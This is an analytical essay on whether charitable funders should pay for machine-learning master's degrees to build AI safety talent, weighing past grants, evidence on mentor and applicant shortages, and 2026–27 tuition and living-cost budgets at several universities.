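# Funding machine-learning master's degrees to build AI safety talent: the case, the costs and the evidence

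## What is being proposed and why it appeals to funders

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Much of it is technical. Researchers study how AI models behave, examine their internal workings to find out why, and design ways to train and monitor them. Others work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that constrain the companies building such systems. Several charitable funders pay to increase the number of people who can do this work. One way they can do this is to fund master's degrees in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The funder pays for a technically strong person to study at a highly ranked university, hoping that the student will gain skills and standing and will also interest classmates and staff in AI safety.

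A typical applicant might be a mathematics graduate who has spent two years as a software engineer and has read about AI safety in the evenings. She has an offer for a one-year master's in machine learning at a highly ranked university, and she asks a funder for tuition and living costs. In return, she promises to run a weekly AI safety reading group for her classmates and to look for safety work afterwards.

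The applicant is invented, but people in roughly her position exist. In *Which Graduate Programs Will Best Set Me Up for a Career*, Zeng (2025) asked an online forum for advice after a first degree in computer science and physics at the University of Michigan. Zeng wanted to work at a leading AI safety company on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Columbia had offered a place on its master's in computer science and wanted an answer by 10 March, but many other universities would not reply until April. Zeng was asking which programme to choose. The invented applicant also asks for money and makes a promise about other people, and these two additions create most of the difficulty for a funder.

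The kind of degree also affects how much research practice a student gets. Students on a taught master's spend one or two years mainly on courses, usually with a project or thesis at the end. Students on a research master's spend most of their time on a thesis under a supervisor. A PhD is a longer research degree, commonly three to six years, that ends in an original dissertation. Many research employers and nearly all universities expect senior staff to have one. Our applicant has chosen a taught degree, so she will learn a lot of what is already known about machine learning but get practice in original research from perhaps one project.

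Funders classify grants like this as field-building, which covers any effort to increase the number, skill or effectiveness of people working on AI safety. Movement-building is the part of field-building that gets other people interested in AI safety and helps them enter the field. Paying the applicant's tuition is field-building that benefits one person. Her reading group is movement-building, and she could in principle do either the degree or the group without the other.

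Large foundations, small-grant funds and fellowship programmes all pay to develop AI safety talent. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. In a call for what it terms capacity-building projects, Open Philanthropy invited proposals ranging from small grants for individuals to multi-year grants for organisations. Small-grant funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund, where a few managers assess applications from individuals and projects, are more likely to pay a single student's tuition. Fellowship programmes use money from foundations to provide stipends, housing and supervision. In a research fellowship of this kind, each participant spends weeks or months doing safety research under a mentor, who is an experienced researcher.

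### The argument as five claims

The idea of paying for a machine-learning master's in order to get both a researcher and a recruiter has no obvious author. Grantmakers have defended parts of it when explaining particular grants. Put together, the case for funding the mathematics graduate needs these claims:

1. AI safety research lacks people whom this route can supply.
2. The degree makes the student more likely to do useful safety work.
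3. The student draws in others who go on to do useful work.
4. The grant causes these gains, which would not have come about without it.
5. The funder could not have bought anything better with the same money.

The claim about useful work concerns only the student, whom the funder chooses. The claim about drawing others in concerns only her classmates and staff, and the university's admissions office chooses the classmates. The claim about a shortage applies to everyone, though unevenly, and a shortage of experienced research leaders would persist for years whatever the funder or the admissions office did. To judge causation, the funder has to ask whether the student would have taken out a loan and gone anyway, or entered the field another way. It also has to ask whether her classmates would have met the same ideas without her, for instance through an existing student group on campus. Only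 the comparison with other uses of the money concerns the funder's options rather than people at the university.

A funder need not believe all five. If the student turns into a good researcher, the grant can pay off even though nobody came to the reading group, and a mediocre researcher might still recruit a very good one. Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Give each claim a 70 per cent chance and treat them as independent. If all five had to hold, the grant would have a 17 per cent chance of success. If either the student's own work or the recruits' work is enough, the chance rises to 31 per cent. (This ignores how large the success would be, which may matter more than whether it happens.)

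However, these claims are connected in a way that creates a problem for the proposal. An energetic, well-organised applicant will probably get more out of the degree and run a better reading group, but she is also the most likely to have found a scholarship, loan or fellowship place without the grant. So the qualities that make a funder confident in a student also tend to reduce the share of her success that the grant caused.

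The package still appeals to funders, partly because they already think field-building works. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, and attributes part of the growth to deliberate recruiting and training. It also cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60 per cent of whom named a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their path. The survey is decent evidence that such projects reach people who end up in the field, but weaker evidence that the projects caused them to enter it. It leaves out people who tried a project and drifted away, and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. The evidence also isn't specific to degrees.

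The other attraction is leverage: an hour spent bringing in a colleague may produce many hours of that colleague's work. 80,000 Hours illustrate this with BlueDot Impact, a seven-person organisation that runs courses on AI safety. It has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now hold full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of those people only 10 per cent more likely to join, the guide reasons, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers. (The figure of nearly 1,000 sits oddly beside a whole field of just over a thousand in 2025, so the two counts probably draw the boundary of the field differently.)

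The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for a reading group. A hundred careers from 7,000 people is one for every 70, so a group of fifteen classmates would yield about a fifth of a career. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because BlueDot's students sought out a course on AI safety, which most classmates on a machine-learning degree have not done. It could be too low because the classmates already have technical training that many newcomers lack. Still, a fifth of a career is far less than the idea of one student turning a department around suggests. Unless the group reaches unusual people, the student's own prospects have to justify most of the grant.

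Field-building can also do harm. 80,000 Hours say it can steer people towards work less useful than their alternatives, bring in people who then do a bad job, or give newcomers a poor first impression. They think these outcomes are much rarer than the good ones, but that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives. This describes a student's classmates at a top department fairly well.

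In December 2021, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues published a report on 34 grants, including $250,000 for a four-year degree in biological sciences at the University of California San Diego, for a student who wanted to reduce biological risks. Asya Bergal, then chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, guessed that attending a good American or British university increases a student's future impact because it helps the student's career and lets them spend longer near others who work on the long-term future. She thought the case was stronger for universities that are better, closer to a geographic hub, and attended by more students who already take the long-term future seriously.

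Meeting the last condition would make the reading group less valuable. Our applicant can learn more from her peers where many of them already think about AI safety, but her group could matter much more where nobody does. A funder can hope for both benefits from one degree but should not count each at its maximum. Bergal also worried that paying for undergraduate degrees was unusually likely to attract people who feign interest in a cause. Paying for a machine-learning master's seems at least as likely to attract them, since graduates can go straight into well-paid jobs in capabilities work, which means making AI systems more powerful, whatever the effect on safety.

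### From scholarships to fellowships

Funders have paid individuals to train for AI safety since at least 2018. That year, Open Philanthropy recommended about $159,000 over two years for the tuition, fees, living expenses and travel of two AI researchers on degree programmes, as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety. It also named the first class of its AI Fellowship for PhD students, which it hoped would foster a community as well as support research.

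Smaller funds followed with money for PhDs. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* report covers a grant of up to $150,000 for Richard Ngo's PhD at Cambridge. Its *May 2021* report included $60,000 for Adam Shimi to spend a year on independent alignment research while moving from theoretical computer science. The December 2021 round included $121,672 for two years of a public policy PhD with a focus on AI safety, and $90,000 for Chad DeChant to finish a computer science PhD at Columbia. DeChant had changed advisers to work on getting AI agents to report their own actions accurately, and his new adviser had no grant to support him. Bergal and colleagues explained that many of the policy and governance jobs he might want require a completed PhD. The case for his grant was clearer than the case for the mathematics graduate's, because the funder could see both the funding gap and what the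 qualification was for.

The number of grants then jumped. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 327 grants over sixteen months, many of them a few thousand dollars for someone to study machine learning or try out alignment research. Three grants, of $10,800, $30,000 and $28,160, supported master's theses. Francis Rhys Ward received two small grants towards a PhD at Imperial College London that combined technical research with community building. Our applicant proposes the same combination for a master's. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022 as donations to the area fell, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new standard.

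The closest published match to the mathematics graduate came in autumn 2023. In their report on the Long-Term Future Fund's next eleven months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a grant of $40,680 to Gabriel Mukobi for nine months' tuition on a computer science master's at Stanford. Mukobi had a perfect grade average from his first degree there, had done alignment internships, and had founded and led Stanford's AI alignment group. Some managers doubted his proposed research directions but did not consider this decisive for a grant meant to build skills. They were also unsure how valuable it is to fund master's degrees in general.

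The managers decided by comparing Mukobi with the weakest graduates they would otherwise fund from MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior researchers with mentors. They thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at setting his own direction and staying motivated. They also expected a master's student to have more social support than an independent researcher, and thought the degree would be useful for a PhD or policy work. But he would probably get less mentoring relevant to alignment.

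Mukobi later reported that he had produced several publications, been accepted by four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and finished a term early, which saved the fund money. Zhang and colleagues also report that he said the grant let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. This suggests he might well have taken the degree without the grant, in which case the fund paid for his time rather than the degree itself. The fund's managers treated his record as an organiser as a sign of leadership, but did not list recruiting classmates among the benefits they were paying for. The closest precedent therefore supports the part of the proposal about developing the student, though only through one exceptional person, and offers little evidence on whether funded students would recruit their classmates.

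Other funders have paid for similar things. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research charity, paid £39,180 in August 2024 for tuition and living costs on a master's in the philosophy of science at the London School of Economics, according to a listing on the grants site Granted AI. The clearest example of a funder hoping to change a university as well as train its students is Open Philanthropy's $77,000 grant for a six-month scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina*, a copy of the grant record, lists encouraging AI safety research within the university as one of its aims. That plan relied on established researchers as mentors and two organisers to run the programme, whereas our applicant would be a newcomer working in her spare time.

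Funders still support PhDs, but much of the growth has come in shorter training. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, offers a PhD fellowship that covers five years of tuition and fees, with a $40,000 annual stipend in the United States, Britain and Canada, according to Granted AI's listing. Among shorter programmes, MATS received $316,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in June 2022, when it lasted eight weeks. Bergal and colleagues recall that junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research when MATS began, and that the programme drew far more qualified applicants than it had places. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* reports a grant of about $140,000 for in-person bootcamps in January 2025.

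Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. 80,000 Hours reports that figure alongside only about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. Fellowships would then train more researchers in one year than the whole field employed in 2025, on the guide's lower bound. In 2018, a funder who wanted to help a promising graduate into AI safety had few places to send her other than a university. For the mathematics graduate, a master's degree now competes with training designed for AI safety. It is also no longer obvious that the field is short of beginners.

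## Checking which people AI safety research is short of

A field can be short of qualified applicants, which leaves posts empty, or short of supervisors, in which case hundreds of qualified people may apply to an organisation that has nobody free to supervise them. Paying for a master's degree can help with the first shortage, but where supervisors are scarce it mostly adds another applicant.

A funder can find out which problem AI safety has by following the route people take from first interest to leading a team. A typical newcomer takes an introductory course, learns to run machine-learning experiments, does a research fellowship and gets a junior job. Some years later they can work without close supervision, and they may eventually lead others. At each stage the funder needs to know how many people arrive, how many places exist, and what stops people from moving on. The mathematics graduate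 would probably leave her degree ready for a fellowship or a first job, so those two stages matter most for her grant.

### How many people are already waiting

The compiler of a September 2025 tally estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. For the newer figures, he used an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety. A curve fitted to the technical numbers since 2010 rises by 21 per cent a year, which would mean roughly 130 more people in technical work in the year after the count.

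These numbers are rough. A researcher at one academic centre said it had about 18 technical staff, but the tally counted ten. Someone at another centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed people did relevant work. The tally's largest omission is probably people in universities and companies who do safety research without calling it that.

The number in training is much larger. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Her review draws on everything she could find in late April 2026 about hiring and training in the field, but she doesn't show how she reached this total. Kairos and Constellation give a similar estimate of 2,000. Żurek held a Constellation fellowship, so the two figures may share data and shouldn't count as independent.

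Even if the tally missed half of the technical field and the field is growing at twice the fitted rate, it would add only about 520 people a year, or one for every four or five fellows. This comparison somewhat overstates how many fellows compete for each post. People who leave the field free up posts, and some fellows go back to a degree or a job they already had. Others are counted more than once; *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* tells newcomers to expect several part-time fellowships in a row before they get a strong result. Even so, it is hard to infer a general shortage of beginners from these numbers.

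Fellowships have also become hard to enter. Żurek found acceptance rates below 3 per cent at many of them, in research she had not yet published. Pivotal, which runs one, reports a rate of roughly 3.5 per cent in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* and describes rates under 5 per cent as very common. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said in the discussion of his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that its rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. The 2025 figure counts everyone who began an application; about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage got in. SPAR, a part-time, unpaid online programme with over 200 participants, accepts about 20 per cent of applicants. Fellowships turn away so many people that *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) offers organisations template letters for pointing them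 elsewhere.

Acceptance rates exaggerate how many people miss out, though, because the same person can apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten programmes, each with 30 places. Every programme accepts 3 per cent of its applicants, but 300 of the 1,000 people get a place, provided nobody takes two. To count the people who miss out, somebody would have to match applicants across programmes.

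Żurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Their staff are presumably rejecting applicants they consider too weak, so more applicants of the same standard wouldn't fill the empty places, but better ones might. The staff may also be wrong about some of those they reject. Żurek points out that even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with job performance, and that programmes with thousands of applications have little time for each one.

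### Why organisations with vacancies turn people away

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS about the people they needed. He also analysed the interviews and wrote the report. He found many talented junior researchers entering the field and too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality of supervision falls, and money doesn't remove that limit. An organisation that grows too fast can overwhelm its experienced staff.

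Employers respond by hiring people who need almost no supervision. They also try hard to avoid bad hires, who would use up supervision they can't spare. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they know. Interviewees put this above credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references carried little weight because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A master's from a famous department is a credential, so on this account it does little by itself to get the mathematics graduate hired, though a thesis supervised by someone safety researchers know and trust could help much more.

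MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, without quantitative analysis. It chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field, and it spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. It also has a stake in the findings, because the report describes fellowships as crucial hiring pipelines, and MATS runs a fellowship and asks for donations. But a training programme gains little from telling funders that employers can't absorb the juniors it trains, so the finding about mentors is more believable than the one about fellowships. Żurek's review reaches the same conclusion about senior researchers, though she warns that she relied heavily on material from MATS and Kidd. She also cites research by BlueDot Impact that reaches a similar conclusion. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* gives a shortage of managers as the reason jobs in the field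 are hard to get.

MATS's own figures, however, suggest that people willing to mentor for a few months are not especially scarce. Kidd writes that mentor applications grow by about 50 per cent a year and participant applications grow even faster. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27 per cent for winter 2026. The shortage must therefore be of mentors whom MATS rates highly, or of people who can supervise a new employee for years. Kidd also estimates that the number of researchers who reach working roles grows by only 25 per cent a year. If these rates held for three years, mentor applications would rise by a factor of 3.4 and the number of working researchers would nearly double. Kidd admits that his essay is less well substantiated than he would like and that he has a conflict of interest as a founder in the field.

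Supervision can't explain every vacancy. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews from 2026, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people who lead organisations or recruit for them. Interviewees described hundreds of applications for single posts, including 670 for one special-projects role, and posts that stayed open for months despite the number of applicants. Some organisations preferred an empty post to the risk of a wrong hire. One hiring manager said that each round produced at least 20 people who immediately looked qualified. Most of this evidence concerns operations and management, and frustrated candidates are probably over-represented because many of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems. But it does show that an advertised vacancy is poor evidence of a lack of applicants. A funder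 who hears that an organisation "can't find people" should ask how many applied and why it turned down the best of those it rejected.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS published an earlier study by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues, based on 31 anonymous interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. They sorted researchers into three types, which the later study also used. Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next, usually within a research direction someone else has set. Connectors develop new directions by linking theory to experiments. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute more by managing people and projects or explaining the work to others.

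| Type | Demand in the 2024 interviews | Demand in the late 2025 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Most organisations wanted them; safety teams at the largest AI companies put experienced ones first | Employers still prefer them, but expect AI systems to take over much of the routine work |
| Connector | Few organisations wanted one without a strong record | Most technical organisations expect them to become more valuable within two years |
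| Amplifier | Organisations of 10 to 30 people put them first | Demand is growing, especially in governance and policy |

The largest change is in what employers expect from juniors. They told MATS that within two to five years they would need fewer people for junior technical execution, such as implementing an experiment that someone else has designed. They already see senior engineers getting more from AI coding tools, because they notice badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. A student who starts a one-year degree in autumn 2027 would look for work in autumn 2028, about three years after these interviews. If the employers are right, the most common entry-level job would be getting scarcer by then.

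The interview findings may not be right. Teichman said that nobody had formally checked how well the 2024 study held up. His impression was that the types remained useful but the emphasis had shifted towards people who combine an Iterator's speed with a Connector's judgement. The 2024 interviewees' predictions about future needs did not consistently agree. MATS also interviewed a different mix of people each time and covered governance more in the later study, so part of the apparent change may come from who was interviewed.

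Both studies found that the scarcest skills develop slowly. yams and colleagues reported that even an Iterator hired from outside AI safety could need six months or more of further training. Connectors take much longer, because they learn mainly by arguing about AI safety with experienced people, who have little time. MATS therefore prefers applicants who are already 90 per cent of the way to being Connectors. In 2024 it was receiving many applications from inexperienced would-be Connectors, whom few employers wanted. According to the later study, research taste is perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. It is the ability to pick promising questions and scope a project without constant guidance. The mathematics graduate would practise this in her thesis, but hardly at all in her courses.

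### The argument that training produces too many researchers

Christopher Clay argued in 2025 that AI safety trains too many people for research and neglects almost everything else. Only three of the more than 20 full-time fellowships he counted were for people who did not want to do research, and those three accepted 2 per cent of applicants or fewer. The leaders of organisations he spoke to mostly agreed that non-research roles were harder to fill. He also cited a survey in which 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, gave priority to leadership, policy expertise and dealing with the media.

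Clay thinks this imbalance does damage in several ways. Someone who would be outstanding in government but is only good at research fails to get a fellowship and may leave the field. Newcomers see that nearly all the organised routes lead to research and conclude that they should become researchers. Employers then come to treat research fellowships as proof of commitment, even for management jobs, so those jobs often go to people who are better at research than at management.

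Żurek supports much of this. She finds shortages of senior operations staff, of people who can build the field, and of research managers, who don't need to be great researchers themselves. She reports that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. But she also counts 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy, so either Clay drew his boundaries narrowly or the gap has shrunk since he wrote. His argument also rests on only about 30 hours of research, and his survey covered effective altruism as a whole. Żurek says it is unclear how far the results of a 2024 survey of that movement apply to AI safety. One experienced hiring manager told Clay that he could teach a technical person to manage adequately, but couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. If that is common, some surplus researchers could become the missing managers,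 and their technical training wouldn't be wasted.

Kidd, whose own programme mostly trains researchers, has come to a similar view about where to recruit. In an interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, he called Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of field-building. On this view, organising may be the scarcer of the two skills the mathematics graduate proposes to practise, so a funder might see her offer to run a reading group as more than an extra attached to a research degree. Żurek regards student organisers as natural recruits for field-building jobs, but finds that most still want to be researchers, partly because research usually pays better.

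### Reasons to keep adding juniors

A long queue of ordinary applicants would matter less if a few people do most of the valuable work. Suppose one researcher in 100 produces as much as 50 ordinary ones. A hundred recruits would then produce as much as 149 ordinary researchers, with one person doing a third of the work. The field would want to keep looking for such people however many applicants it had.

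Whether this justifies funding a particular degree depends on whether funders can spot such people early. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a senior researcher's assessments of how promising 60 junior AI safety researchers had seemed at first and how they seemed later. The average rating changed by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37. The two who turned out strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Two people are too few to prove much, and these are one person's judgements made in hindsight. Still, if exceptional researchers are this hard to recognise, a funder would do better to give many people a cheap trial than to spend tens of thousands of dollars on one early guess.

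Unfilled posts are a better argument for funding some students. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement enlarges the field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Suppose the funded student would do work worth 100 in a post and the runner-up would do work worth 95. Hiring the funded student adds 5, plus whatever the runner-up goes on to do. If the post would otherwise have stood empty for a year, she adds the full 100 for that year. A graduate good enough to fill a post that employers keep leaving empty therefore adds far more than one who narrowly beats many other applicants, even if the two graduates differ only modestly in ability.

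People also disagree about what "good enough" means. Kidd thinks the field can grow quickly without losing quality, because funders and programmes can keep their standards high. He points to rising mentor ratings and coding scores at MATS. A critic replied that the quality of MATS participants had plainly fallen, and that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival by the end of a programme. Kidd disputed the second claim. Both could be partly right, since coding scores don't measure whether someone understands the risk. A highly ranked machine-learning degree selects for the skills Kidd measures, so the funder has to check for itself whether applicants understand the risk.

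A field that stops taking juniors will eventually run out of mentors, but more juniors now won't necessarily mean more mentors later. A mentor with time for four people trains four, whether 40 or 400 apply. If the mathematics graduate takes one of those places, she adds to the future supply of mentors only to the extent that she is more likely to become one than the person she displaced. Future mentors also don't all have to start as juniors in AI safety, since experienced machine-learning researchers can move across from other work.

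The succession argument is stronger for a degree than for a fellowship when the university provides its own supervision. 80,000 Hours note that much relevant academic work isn't labelled as safety research, including work on how models function internally and on inputs designed to fool them. A professor in one of these areas may have time for a master's student even when every safety organisation is full. The student would then learn from a supervisor the field wasn't using, and would later need less of a safety researcher's time. This only works if the student gets substantial supervision, which a taught master's may not provide.

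### Which graduates would ease a shortage

The best candidates for relieving the mentor shortage are experienced people who lack one specific thing a degree provides. An engineer who has led a team for eight years might need a grounding in machine learning before she can manage safety research. She would already have the judgement about people and code that MATS's interviewees find scarce, and within a few years she could be supervising others. The same reasoning favours an established researcher from another quantitative field over a recent graduate with better marks. However, both the engineer and the established researcher may be able to pay for the degree without help.

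Information security is another promising gap to fill. In an analysis that Żurek cites, AI companies asked for security skills in nearly half of their job listings on 80,000 Hours' board, and she knows of very few programmes that train people for these jobs. She is unsure how long this demand will last as AI systems get better at security work. Students who combine machine learning with government experience could also help, because many technically strong candidates don't understand how policy gets made. MATS's interviewees thought people learned this mainly by working in government, so students would need to do such work before or after the degree.

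The clearest sign that a younger student would contribute is a record of finding her own research questions and finishing the work. Someone like Gabriel Mukobi, the Stanford master's student, might use the degree to move towards leading research. 80,000 Hours says that the vast majority of research leads have a PhD, and that admission to a top-20 machine-learning PhD programme probably takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a co-authored paper at a major conference. A master's with real research time could help a student reach that standard, though she would still be years from running a team.

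The mathematics graduate described so far would mostly add to the pool of junior applicants. After a year of courses and one project, she would probably apply for the same fellowships and junior jobs as thousands of others, and whoever took her on would have to supervise her closely. She may not even need the degree to apply, since 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for junior research posts now, though that advice may be out of date given what employers told MATS in late 2025. Her case would be much stronger if she had already worked with a safety researcher who would vouch for her, or if a professor with time to spare had agreed to supervise a substantial thesis.

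## What the degree costs and who would otherwise pay

A student from abroad would need about $77,000 for two years at EPFL in Lausanne, $89,000 for a year at Cambridge, or $193,000 for two years at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. These totals exclude the salary she gives up while studying. A funder could therefore pay more than twice as much for one student as for another with similar prospects. A student who has savings, a scholarship or access to a loan may also enrol without the grant. In that case, the grant would change only how much she owes afterwards and how much free time she has during the degree.

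### Fees and living costs in 2026–27

British universities typically charge overseas students about twice what they charge home students. Imperial College London's one-year *Computing (Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning)* degree costs £24,600 for home students and £46,000 for overseas students. EU students who started after July 2021 pay the overseas rate, except those from Ireland. But a master's in AI applications and innovation, on the fee list for Imperial's *Faculty of Engineering*, costs £46,000 for both home and overseas students.

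Mastersportal's *Machine Learning* lists fees of £21,500 and £42,700 for UCL's course. Whatuni's *Machine Learning MSc* lists £20,500 and £39,800 for the same course, probably the previous year's prices. Cambridge's machine-learning master's lasts 11 months and requires a first-class degree, according to Prospects' *Machine Learning and Machine Intelligence*. The Cambridge fees in the table below are for a related course, listed in Mastersportal's *Human Inspired AI Master at University of Cambridge*.

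EPFL and ETH Zurich, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, are far cheaper. The ETH Board (2024), which oversees both, tripled tuition for foreigners who move to Switzerland to study, but they still pay only CHF 2,190 a semester, against CHF 730 for everyone else. Foreigners who already lived in Switzerland for work, with their parents or as refugees pay the lower fee (EPFL, *Tuition fee and other fees*).

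American private universities generally charge students the same regardless of nationality. Each college at Carnegie Mellon sets its own graduate fees, and the university's *2026-2027 Cost of Attendance* lists $60,900 a year for a master's in its science college. That figure is used here as a proxy for the machine-learning master's, which is in a different college, the School of Computer Science. Stanford's *2026-2027 Graduate and Professional Tuition Rates* lists $23,239 a quarter for 11 to 18 units of graduate engineering and $15,100 a quarter for 8 to 10 units.

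| University and course | Length | Home fee | Overseas fee | Estimated living costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, Human-Inspired AI | 1 year | £19,674 | £48,192 | £14,895 |
| Imperial, Computing (AI and Machine Learning) | 1 year | £24,600 | £46,000 | London prices, as for UCL |
| UCL, Machine Learning | 1 year | £21,500 | £42,700 | £18,044 for rent alone |
| EPFL | 2 years | CHF 1,460 a year | CHF 4,380 a year | CHF 25,219 a year |
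| ETH Zurich | 2 years | CHF 1,460 a year | CHF 4,380 a year | At least CHF 26,400 a year |
| Carnegie Mellon, science master's | Up to 2 years | $60,900 a year | Same | $34,834 an academic year |
| Stanford, graduate engineering | 1 to 2 years | $69,717 for three full quarters | Same | $61,142 for 12 months |

The living-cost estimates don't all cover the same things. The Cambridge figure is from the University of Cambridge's *Course Fees and funding* for a different master's, and is less than a year's rent at £347 a week in UCL's postgraduate halls. The Zurich figure is twelve times the monthly minimum in the University of Zurich's *Tuition & Cost of Living*. Stanford University's *Financing Your Master's Degree* includes $25,330 for rent and $8,808 for health insurance. EPFL's *Financing your studies* advises students to plan for about CHF 29,000 a year plus tuition, but its itemised budget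 for foreigners is nearly CHF 4,000 lower, mainly because they can use cheaper health insurance.

Fees also rise each year. A student who applies this autumn would start in 2027, when Imperial College London's *Artificial Intelligence* course will cost £25,850 for home students and £48,300 for overseas students, about 5 per cent more than Imperial's machine-learning course costs in 2026.

### What "highly ranked" measures

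A funder who wants to pay only for highly ranked universities has to choose a ranking. TopUniversities' *ETH Zurich* lists the university as joint eighth in the QS World University Rankings for 2027, but QS rates the whole university rather than the student's department. Carnegie Mellon University advertises 14th place among American universities and first place for undergraduate programmes in AI and computer science. A top-ten rule would exclude Carnegie Mellon if it used the national university ranking and include it if it used the undergraduate programme ranking, and neither ranking rates its master's degrees.

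Rankings of research departments are more useful to PhD students than to taught master's students. CSRankings, a website that many computer scientists consult, counts the papers a department's staff publish at selected conferences. A PhD student will spend years writing such papers with those staff, while a taught master's student may know them mainly as lecturers. On Imperial's machine-learning course, a master's student would take one compulsory module and between five and eleven optional ones, and complete an individual project. She couldn't learn from the department's publication count how good the modules are, or whether a well-known researcher would have time to supervise her project.

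Classmates at a highly ranked university should be strong. Imperial, for example, asks applicants to its machine-learning course for a first-class degree with a substantial computing component. A famous name may also help with PhD admissions and with employers outside AI safety, though the safety organisations that MATS interviewed gave credentials little weight. A funder who cares mainly about research training would learn more by asking who supervised last year's projects than by looking up the university's rank.

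### Three budgets

The budgets below are for a student who is a foreigner in all three countries. They use 2026–27 prices throughout and assumed exchange rates of $1.35 to the pound and $1.25 to the Swiss franc. The visa costs, flights to Europe and British health surcharge are round-number estimates. The personal costs and the yearly travel allowance of $1,756 for the American degree come from Carnegie Mellon University's *2026-2027 Cost of Attendance* for its Institute for Strategy and Technology.

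| | EPFL, two years | Cambridge, one year | Carnegie Mellon, two academic years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition and compulsory fees | $11,200 | $65,100 | $122,300 |
| Housing, food, books and personal costs | $59,500 | $20,100 | $59,500 |
| Health insurance or surcharge | $3,500 | $1,500 | $6,700 |
| Visa and travel | $2,500 | $1,800 | $4,200 |
| **Total** | **$76,700** | **$88,500** | **$192,700** |
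| Take-home salary given up (not in the total) | $120,000 | $55,000 | $105,000 |

Living costs make up 78 per cent of the Swiss total but 23 per cent of the Cambridge one. A funder who paid only tuition would therefore cover very little of the EPFL student's costs and most of the Cambridge student's. A 10 per cent rise in the franc against the dollar would add about $7,400 to the Swiss budget.

A home student at Cambridge would need £34,569, or about $46,700, for tuition and living costs. In the US, the total depends heavily on how fast the student finishes. Stanford's computer science master's requires 45 units. A student who took nine units a quarter for five quarters would pay $75,500 in tuition and perhaps another $76,000 in living costs over fifteen months. If she took fifteen units a quarter, she would finish in nine months and spend a total of about $116,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's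 grant for Gabriel Mukobi's tuition at Stanford works out at $13,560 a quarter, so he was probably taking the lighter load.

### The salary the student gives up

The salary row assumes that the mathematics graduate takes home $60,000 a year as a software engineer. She would miss 11 months of that pay at Cambridge, 21 at Carnegie Mellon and 24 at EPFL. The lost pay is an opportunity cost of the degree, and she bears it unless the grant replaces it.

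Only part of her lost salary should be added to the total, because she would have spent some of it on rent and food anyway. At Cambridge, the grant would give her $20,100 to live on instead of $55,000 in pay, leaving her $34,900 worse off. If the funder also made up that difference, it would pay $123,400 in total. The same calculation gives $137,200 for EPFL and $238,200 for Carnegie Mellon. EPFL is the cheapest for the funder if her lost pay is ignored, but counting it makes EPFL more expensive than Cambridge, because the degree keeps her out of work for an extra year.

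Few funders would replace an applicant's whole salary, and she may be willing to lose it if she expects the degree to lead to better-paid or more interesting work. Someone who can't find a job gives up almost nothing, while an engineer with eight years' experience could give up several times as much as a recent graduate. A standard grant for tuition and living costs is therefore least attractive to the engineer, who might be more useful to AI safety. If an applicant would otherwise have spent the year doing safety research, the field also loses that work, whatever the size of the grant.

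### Who pays if the funder says no

A grant is worth only the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. A rejected applicant might find the money elsewhere and take the same degree, choose a cheaper university, wait a year, stay in her job, or try to enter AI safety through a research fellowship. A funder needs some idea of how likely each outcome is. The other funding available to an applicant depends largely on her nationality.

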